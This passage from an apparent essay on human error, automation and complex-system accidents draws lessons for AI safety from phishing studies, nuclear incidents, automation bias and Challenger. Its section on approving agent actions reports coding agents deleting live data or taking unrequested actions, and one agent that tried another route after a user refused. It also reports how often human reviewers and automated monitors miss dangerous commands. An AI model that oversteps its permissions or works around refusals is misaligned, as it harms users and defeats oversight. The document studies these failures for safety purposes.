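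Warnings worked far better. People who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 among those who saw the short warning and 893 among those who saw the detailed one, in groups of about the same size. These numbers may overstate the warnings' effect, as Lain and colleagues acknowledge. The company put warnings only on its own fake emails, so some employees may have worked out that a warning meant the email was part of an exercise.

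Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. They ran ten phishing campaigns over eight months and found no significant relationship between having recently completed the compulsory annual security course and resisting the emails. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that two members of the team, presenting the results at the Black Hat security conference, gave the reduction in phishing rates as just 1.7 percent.

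The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. The trade publication HR Dive reports that 1.8 percent of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The rate varied by a factor of 17 within one workforce, and a real attacker can choose which email to send.

Tóth (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about training after following more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year. Continuous exercises and training halved the rate of successful phishing within six months. Some of the improvement may have come from employees learning to recognise the exercises, so the two randomised experiments deserve more weight. But those experiments tested training as companies usually deliver it, and better training may well exist.

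Even training that halves the error rate is a poor defence if an attacker needs only one victim. The employees in Lain and colleagues' experiment fell for about 4 percent of the emails overall. Suppose an attacker sends a similar email to 100 people who decide independently. The chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. If training cuts the individual rate to 2 percent, the chance is still about 87 percent.

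The same 100 people are very good at raising the alarm, because only one of them has to do it. The company in the experiment gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. The researchers estimated from the speed of the reports that a phishing email to 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, very likely including one within five minutes. In the last five months, employees' reports led to the discovery of 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns. A quick report doesn't protect a colleague who has already typed in a password, but the company can then block the email for everyone else and change that password before the thief does much with it.

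### Making the error harmless or impossible

After their experiment, the San Diego researchers advised organisations to concentrate on technical measures, including a second step at sign-in and password managers that work only on the correct website. The strongest measure is phishing-resistant sign-in, which uses a hardware security key or a passkey on a phone or laptop. The device holds a secret for each website and never reveals it. The browser gives the device the site's address. On a fake site the address doesn't match, so the device has no secret to use, even if the page fools the employee. An employee who clicks on the link has no password to give away. A six-digit code sent by text message is weaker, because a person can type it into the fake page and the attacker can immediately use it on the real one.

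In 2018 Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. The claim is Google's own, but it is hard to imagine any training course achieving the same in a workforce of that size.

A safe default protects people who never choose a setting. In one sample of cloud customers, Verizon found that 37 percent had at least one administrator account on a rented computing service where the second sign-in step was switched off. The figure was 14 percent on the data service Snowflake, where criminals had used stolen passwords to steal from many customers in 2024. Verizon's analysts suppose that customers had learned from those thefts. But in October 2024 Snowflake also began to require the second step by default for people using new accounts, which may explain part of the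 difference.

Other settings are harder to get right in advance. When Verizon's analysts looked at weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems, they found that half of the problems remained after almost eight months. They point out that it is often unclear which permissions in a large cloud system are excessive.

The choice of programming language can also make some errors harder to make. In the older languages C and C++, programmers must track which parts of memory each piece of code may use, and a mistake may let an attacker read private data or take over the machine. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes. In Rust, for example, the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects code that breaks the rules for using memory, unless the programmer has marked that code as exempt from some of them.

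Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code in place. According to Google, memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The yearly number also fell, from 223 to fewer than 50, so the share did not shrink merely because other kinds of flaw became more common. In November 2025 the company reported that the share had dropped below 20 percent. It had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release, compared with an estimated 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. Android's programmers presumably still made mistakes, but the compiler caught them.

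Each of these measures deals with one kind of error. Rust, for example, will still compile a program whose author forgot to check whether the user is allowed to see a file. Attackers who can't phish a password may phone the IT help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a security key, and ask for a new way to sign in. Verizon's analysts call this pretexting and found that it was the first step in 6 percent of breaches, including several prominent ransomware attacks. If the help desk can replace anyone's sign-in after a single phone call, the person who answers has become the weakest link.

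### Who can defeat everything with one slip

Premise 2 is still true if read literally, because people design security keys and write compilers. But security can depend on people in very different ways. A company that uses passwords depends on every employee every working day, while one that uses security keys depends mostly on a few engineers, who can test their work before anyone relies on it, and on whoever handles lost keys. People are the weakest link where a design lets one person's mistake compromise the whole system, and designers can often change that without making anyone more careful.

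AI developers have several such positions. Engineers who can change the code that scores a model's output during training hold one, like whoever flipped the sign of the reward at OpenAI. People who configure a sandbox hold another, if a single wrong setting can connect it to the internet. Administrators who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, hold a third. If an intruder steals the weights through an administrator's account, the developer can't get them back, and the thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring. A help-desk worker who can reset an administrator's sign-in has nearly as much power as the administrator.

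Some of these people work for other companies. Verizon found that suppliers or other outside parties were involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent the year before. A developer that requires two of its own engineers to approve every change to its training code may still run software that a supplier's employee can change without anyone else's approval.

The developers as a group may also form a weakest-link system. If a stolen or badly tested model from any one of them could cause a catastrophe, the public is only as safe as the least careful company makes it, and more companies mean more risk. Varian found that making a party in such a group pay for a failure, regardless of how careful it was, is not in general enough. His solution is a legal standard of care that everyone must meet, and those who fall short pay for the losses they cause others. Payment afterward would help little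 if a catastrophe were large enough to bankrupt the company responsible, so a standard for AI developers would need inspectors who can enforce it beforehand.

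## Whether removing people removes the errors

If one person's slip can defeat a whole system, an obvious remedy is to give that person's job to a machine, which doesn't get tired or skip checks to leave early. With enough machines, premise 2, that every safeguard depends on people somewhere, might no longer be true. Engineers tried this in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits long before AI agents existed.

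### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought that automation could make the problem of human error worse. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in a running plant. Bainbridge admitted that few figures were available, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. The later review of risky events at American reactors supports her claim, since design errors appeared in more of those events than operating errors did.

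Designers also automate only what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than running the process by hand used to be. Skill fades without practice, so an operator who has only watched for years may perform like a novice, overshooting in one direction and then the other when an experienced operator could bring the process to a new level with a few small adjustments. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator has to act, so the task takes more skill than on an ordinary day. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for this.

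Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. And if the company bought the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, then checking those decisions one by one is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" for the operator.

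She recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and frequent simulator practice for failures slow enough for an operator to handle. She suspected that operators of the most reliable systems would need the most training, because they get the least practice. Her paper doesn't compare accident rates before and after automation, so it doesn't show whether automated plants are safer overall, but it does explain why the errors that remain may be harder to correct.

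### How the staff of Fukushima Daini cooled their reactors

People also prevent accidents. One of the best-documented cases is Fukushima Daini, a Japanese power station whose four reactors were at full power when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The control rods went in automatically within about two minutes. Half an hour later, a tsunami flooded the seaside buildings that housed the cooling pumps. *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response* (Kawamura and Narabayashi, 2021) reports that three of the reactors lost every system for removing heat, as well as their emergency cooling pumps.

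The fuel was still producing decay heat. The operators first injected water with a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam. They then lowered the reactor's pressure enough to use an ordinary water-supply system, which was not designed to cool a core but which accident planners had listed as a backup. This kept the fuel covered with water, but heat and pressure built up in the containment. The staff prepared to vent steam outside in case they could not restore proper cooling in time.

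More waves kept coming, so nobody could safely inspect the damage until about ten that night, and the inspection lasted until five in the morning. The staff chose to repair whichever cooling system needed fewer new motors. The military flew in some motors from the manufacturer's stock, and trucks brought others from another power station. On 13 March about 200 people laid nine kilometres of power cable by hand. The station's superintendent, Masuda (2014), writes in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response* that this would normally take 20 people more than a month. Cooling restarted in the first of the three reactors early the next morning, and by 7:15 on 15 March all four reactors were in cold shutdown, cool enough that the water no longer boiled.

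Masuda and Kawamura worked for the company that owned the station, so they had reason to present the response favourably. They also acknowledge that the staff still had one outside power line and the instruments that showed water level and pressure. At Fukushima Daiichi, 12 kilometres up the coast, staff lost almost all their power and three reactors melted down.

Nobody could have programmed a machine to do what the Daini staff did, because nobody had foreseen that combination of damage. But a machine inserted the rods, which had to happen at once, and the steam-driven pump then gave people time to think. Masuda compares the lesson to a flat tyre. He cares more about carrying a spare and having people who know how to fit it than about making tyres that never go flat.

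### Automation bias

Most people who check machines see output that is nearly always right, and they get used to accepting it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion, even when evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists thought an AI system was advising them, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

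| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have done alone, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving their accuracy.

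Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her team measured how an AI tool's mistakes affect people reading mammograms, in a small study from July 2026 that the radiology news site AuntMinnie describes in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Among the cancers the tool missed, the typical reader found 71 percent when working alone but only 39 percent with the tool. Where the tool raised a false alarm, the readers did better than they had alone. They could reject a wrong warning but were much worse at noticing a missing one, which is worrying for anyone who relies on people to catch dangerous failures that a machine doesn't flag.

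Training does not seem to eliminate the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to use ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those given the flawed advice scored an average of 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. About 70 percent of the doctors in each group used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

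Having other AI models check the advice may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 doctors and a similar design. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, averaged across three unrelated AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

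### Approving what an AI agent does

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or delete a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

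Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks without knowing what the company was measuring. Once in each session, a request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that used an AI model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

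The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the testers tended to miss the same commands as the check, so using both would have been barely safer than using the check alone.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers may also have been less careful because their own work was not at risk. The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

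Other evidence suggests that approvals are often superficial. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none. The sample was not representative, and heavier users may hear of more incidents, but knowing of incidents was not enough to make developers careful.

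User review of AI agents can fail partly because the requests for approval are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

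Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to fix this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually blocked about as many of those seven as an automated reviewer did. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They got about 11 requests each instead of 18, but their block rate for the seven actions was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. They had mostly chosen "ask me" instead of "never", and then said yes when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

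Even a refusal may not stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make these decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent try another way. Human approval is a reasonable safeguard for a few important decisions that the person understands. Developers probably overestimate it if they rely on it to stop one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones.

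### Whether AI makes different mistakes

Society has many ways to catch human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people err when they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments before closing a wound. Bruce Schneier, who once called users the biggest security risk, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that such checks may fail when a machine does the work. They say that people err mostly at the edges of their knowledge, make mistakes in clusters and often know when a subject is beyond them. Language models, they say, err seemingly at random across all subjects and sound just as confident when they are wrong. A supervisor who checks the difficult parts of a job most closely could therefore miss an absurd error in an easy part.

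Newer evidence contradicts some of this. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models questions about everyday situations. People and models tended to fail on the same ones. Both could say that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but both often went wrong if the soup was on the table, where it would cool. The people answered only 71 percent of the questions correctly on average, and people in a second group often repeated their errors when asked the same question again, so they weren't just guessing.

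*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Both people and models tended to adopt rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. Small changes to a correct solution explained only about half of the wrong answers, and people's and models' errors may be less alike in the other half.

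The resemblance also seems to weaken as models improve. In Studdiford and Lupyan's test, the strongest models scored close to 90 percent, but their answers matched the human pattern less well. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) similarly finds that models misread sentences as people do only if they are neither too weak nor too strong. Models and people can also fail the same question in different ways. In the digit-recall tests in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), 55 percent of people's wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 87 percent for models prompted to imitate human memory.

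Schneier and Sanders were therefore wrong that AI errors are random, at least for these kinds of reasoning, but they may be right about the errors that remain in the best models. None of these experiments tested their point about misplaced confidence. Similarity between AI and human errors also has a drawback, because a checker who makes the same mistakes as the machine will miss them, whereas one who makes different mistakes might catch them.

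### When a swap would prevent catastrophes

Machines already make fewer errors than people at some tasks, and people who overrule them can make the result worse. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 percent of difficult written kidney cases without AI help and 57.5 percent with it. They rarely abandoned a correct answer because of the AI. The AI model GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 percent. These results strongly support using AI in diagnosis, but the scores count every wrong answer equally, while the risk of catastrophe depends on the worst ones.

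Suppose the staff of a facility make 1,000 errors a year, and one error in a million leads to a catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 a year. A machine that replaces them makes 100 errors a year, but one in 50,000 leads to a catastrophe. The expected number is now 0.002 a year, so the risk has doubled even though there are 90 percent fewer errors. Replacing people with a machine that makes a tenth as many errors lowers the risk only if each error is less than ten times as likely to lead to a catastrophe.

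That share could rise because copies of a model have the same flaws. Thousands of copies might misread the same form at once, a common-cause failure that is rare among human clerks. The share could also rise because faults become harder to see. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Finally, it could rise because the company no longer employs anyone who could do what the Daini staff did.

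The share could also fall, since a machine can react within seconds and stays alert all night. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged and found severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose which method to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and none of this harm was close to a catastrophe. The comparison is still better evidence for replacing people than an average score, because it measures severity.

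Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. An AI agent that can do irreversible damage with a single command meets her description, since by the time a person sees the result, it is too late to step in.

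## Whether complex systems are bound to have accidents

Like Bainbridge, Charles Perrow thought people should not build some systems at all. His reason was that they would have serious accidents even with well-made machines and conscientious staff. His theory of normal accidents is the main support for premise 3, that in a complex system some errors get past all the safeguards.

### Complexity and coupling

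*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, explains that every part of a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and its operators. Engineers therefore add alarms, backups and buffers, which usually work. A normal accident begins when small failures combine in a way that bypasses these safeguards and baffles the operators.

Faults are more likely to interact unexpectedly in a system with high interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that operators can't see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault late in the process can upset an earlier stage. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

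Tight coupling determines whether the trouble spreads. Besides leaving little time, it means that the steps have a fixed order and that a failed part has few substitutes. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over a sick lecturer's class. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. If part of it gives way, the rest may follow, but people can understand why. Perrow put the two properties on a chart:

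| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Normal accidents belong to the top right of Perrow's chart, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Even there, he expected them to be rare and most accidents to come from ordinary component failures, which people could prevent. The same two properties also require conflicting kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, because someone who can see the whole system has to respond at once. Complexity requires local discretion, because only the people close to a strange fault have much chance of understanding it.

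In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that precautions can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, for example, the builders had added zirconium plates as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Such cases show that a safeguard can backfire, but not that safeguards do more harm than good on average. Safeguards also vary in how much complexity they add, and a thick concrete shell adds much less than a backup pump with its own valves and sensors.

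### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor had two water circuits. The first carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where water in the second boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, kept the pressure in the first circuit high enough to stop its water from boiling. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser.

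The Three Mile Island accident began 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission on the accident reconstructed it in *The Need for Change* (1979).

| Time from the start | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pumps that feed the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down | Alarms begin, more than 100 of them within minutes |
| 8 seconds | Pressure has opened a relief valve on the pressuriser, and the control rods drop into the core | The crew responds as for a routine shutdown |
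| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close, but it sticks open | An indicator light leads the crew to believe that it has closed |
| 14 seconds | Backup feed pumps are running, but two closed valves block their water | An operator misses the warning lights for the valves, one of them hidden by a maintenance tag |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start to inject about 1,000 gallons a minute into the first circuit | The pressuriser level is rising, and the crew fears that the circuit will overfill |
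| 4½ minutes | Injection falls below 100 gallons a minute | An operator has shut off one emergency pump and throttled the other |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor begins to boil, and the steam pushes more water into the pressuriser | The rising level seems to confirm that there is plenty of water |
| 8 minutes | Water reaches the steam generators | An operator finds the two closed valves and opens them |
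| 73 to 100 minutes | The main coolant pumps shake because they are pumping steam as well as water | The crew turns them off to protect them |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops, with the top of the core already out of the water | Someone has closed a second valve behind the relief valve |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | Full injection resumes, but for only 18 minutes | Radiation alarms are sounding, and the station manager soon declares a general emergency |

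The core would have survived if the crew had left the emergency pumps alone. But instructors had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure and damage the equipment. The temperature of the pipe below the relief valve was also a clue to the leak. It reached 285°F, and under one procedure, anything above 200°F was a sign that the valve was open. The crew dismissed the reading because a valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe always ran hot.

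The indicator light was itself a safety improvement. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) reports that the plant's owners installed it after the valve had failed once before. The light showed whether the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

Despite the damage to the core, the accident exposed the two million people nearby to very little radiation. The average extra dose was about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

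Perrow counted four failures, each of which the crew could easily have handled if it had happened alone: the loss of the feed pumps, the two closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. His count may overstate the role of complexity. The commission found that the closed valves had no significant effect on the outcome, though they distracted the crew. The stuck relief valve, the misleading light and a training rule that was wrong for the situation were enough to destroy the core.

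### The earlier near miss at Davis-Besse

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that for the first twenty minutes his crew and plant responded almost exactly as those at Three Mile Island later did. Then he realised what was wrong, and the crew closed the second valve. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the core was unharmed.

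Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. He wanted the company to send operators clear instructions. In Perrow's account, the memo went to the customer service division, which was more worried about overfilling the pressuriser. After months of silence, a colleague ran into the division's manager at the water cooler and asked about the memo. The manager said something to the effect that there was no problem and hurried off to a meeting. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had independently described the same danger, but nobody passed either warning on to the operators.

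Three Mile Island is therefore an awkward example for a theory about interactions that nobody foresees. Perrow replied that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Power companies were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and no operator could have remembered them all. He also pointed out that the instructions Babcock & Wilcox issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant, and that experts then revised them to be closer to the old ones.

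His reply explains why nobody acted on the warnings, but the accident was still foreseeable, since at least two engineers had foreseen it in writing. The President's Commission also called such an accident eventually "inevitable", but it meant inevitable given poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. Organisations can correct all of these.

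### Three meanings of "inevitable"

An inevitable accident could be one that is:

- **certain to happen**, so that a given system will have it during its working life;
- **expected at some rate**, such as once in so many years of operation across an industry;
- **not removable by better operators**, so that some risk would remain even if the staff were as good as people can be.

Perrow's evidence best supports the claim about operators. The crew at Three Mile Island followed their training, and the light misled them. More diligent people with the same training could easily have cut the injection too. Derivan's recovery shows that a good operator can sometimes catch the problem, so better operators would lower the risk but not eliminate it.

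The evidence for a particular rate is weaker. A government study from 1974 estimated how often small leaks would damage a core. From its figures, the President's Commission concluded that the industry should have expected such an accident within its first 400 reactor-years, which had already passed. That estimate came from adding up known kinds of failure, without any theory of complexity. In 1981 Perrow forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in the next five years. He didn't define "near accident" precisely enough for anyone to check the forecast, but no American power reactor melted down in the next four decades.

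The theory does not show that a given plant is certain to have an accident, and *Normal Accidents* gives no estimate of how long one would take to happen. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* quotes Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to reconcile Perrow with his critics, as saying that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". If an accident would take ten thousand years to happen, its inevitability does not matter for a plant that will close after sixty.

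Perrow also distinguished accidents from catastrophes, which he thought were hard to produce. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. American officials later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, for reasons such as the wind blowing the other way or few people living nearby. Perrow concluded that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong together. If he is right, premise 4, that some failure is nearly certain, is not enough to show that disaster is likely.

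Two members of the President's Commission drew opposite lessons from the same evidence. Russell Peterson, president of the National Audubon Society, a conservation group, wrote that complexity and human shortcomings "will lead to a much more serious accident somewhere, sometime". Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering, stressed that the safety equipment had worked, and cited calculations that the containment would have held even if the whole core had melted. Chernobyl and Fukushima proved Peterson right about the world's reactors as a group. Pigford was addressing how much harm a reactor failure causes, and the failure at Three Mile Island caused very little.

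Designers may be able to prevent accidents that better operators can't. After 1979, Babcock & Wilcox arranged for its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did, which made them less dependent on the relief valve. Perrow himself observed that most systems that start out complex and tightly coupled become less so over time. Air traffic controllers, for instance, now keep aircraft further apart on narrower routes, so a problem with one plane is less likely to affect another.

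### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with remarkably few accidents. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a nuclear power station. A carrier seems to meet Perrow's conditions. Jets land on a short, moving deck next to fuel and bombs, and much of the crew is young and leaves within a few years.

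The researchers found that these organisations trained constantly, used overlapping checks and treated small irregularities as warnings. They also had a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma about central control. In routine work, a carrier's crew follows the chain of command. When the pace picks up, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on deck can stop a landing. This works because everyone has already absorbed the same priorities. In one often-told case, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched for the tool. After the crew found it, the commanders praised the seaman at a ceremony.

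This research is good evidence that good organisation can greatly lower the accident rate. It doesn't disprove Perrow, because he expected normal accidents to be rare. The researchers also chose organisations that already had good records, so they might have left out a group with the same habits and one terrible accident. Some of the systems are also less tightly coupled than they look. For example, a pilot who can't land on an aircraft carrier can usually circle and try again.

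The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The military had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, an apparent sign of high reliability, but Sagan found many false alarms and close calls in its files. He also found units that hid their mistakes or drew the wrong lessons from them. He judged that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. A record without disasters can come from good practice, luck or both, so one has to look at the near misses to tell which.

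### Reliable parts and safe systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. A system can therefore be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable, as was probably the case when NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander's legs were supposed to trigger a sensor when they touched the ground. Investigators concluded that the jolt of unfolding the legs had most likely triggered it early, and that the software had responded by shutting down the engines about 40 metres up. The legs, the sensor and the software all worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash.

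Leveson treats an accident as a failure to enforce a constraint on the system's behaviour. An engineer using her method starts with the harm to avoid, states a constraint that would prevent it, and works out who or what enforces that constraint and with what information. At Three Mile Island, one constraint was that water must cover the core. The operators could enforce it only if they knew the water level and the position of the relief valve. They had no gauge for the level, and the indicator light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. An engineer could have found both gaps from the design without predicting which pump would fail first.

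This partly answers Perrow. Nobody can list every path to an accident in a complex system, but engineers may not have to if they can block the harm at the point where the paths meet. The method still depends on people choosing the right constraints and noticing when a change to the system has undermined one. It also works best for harms that engineers can state precisely, since "water must cover the core" is much easier to check than "the AI system must not manipulate its users".

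*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) The paper argues that companies treat good test scores as evidence of safety, although a test of the model measures only one component of the system. One of its examples is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost the health system less than equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem.

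Kroll and colleagues also reject the question of existential risk from AI, because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. Their evidence doesn't justify rejecting it. Leveson's method starts from whatever loss the analyst wants to prevent, which can be a very large one. They are also wrong to present Chernobyl as an accident in which nobody departed from procedure, since the crew changed the test on the spot.

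### How organisations get used to danger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years investigating why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damage to O-rings after earlier flights and openly reported it. Each time a shuttle came back safely, they and their managers became more willing to accept the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, nobody knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives, and most people followed the rules for approving a launch. But by the time of the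 Challenger launch, those who wanted to delay had to prove that it was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. Shuttles had flown 24 times without disaster, but that record was compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 12 percent per flight (at the 95 percent confidence level).

Perrow did not regard *Challenger* as a normal accident, because he thought people could have avoided it. Vaughan's work complicates his distinction between normal and preventable accidents. Engineers proposed a workable solution in time, but the organisation was very unlikely to adopt it. Her theory suggests that accidents that look easy to prevent may keep happening in organisations under pressure.

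Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They identify four causes in *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019:

- Schedules and competition put pressure on people to skip or rush safety work.
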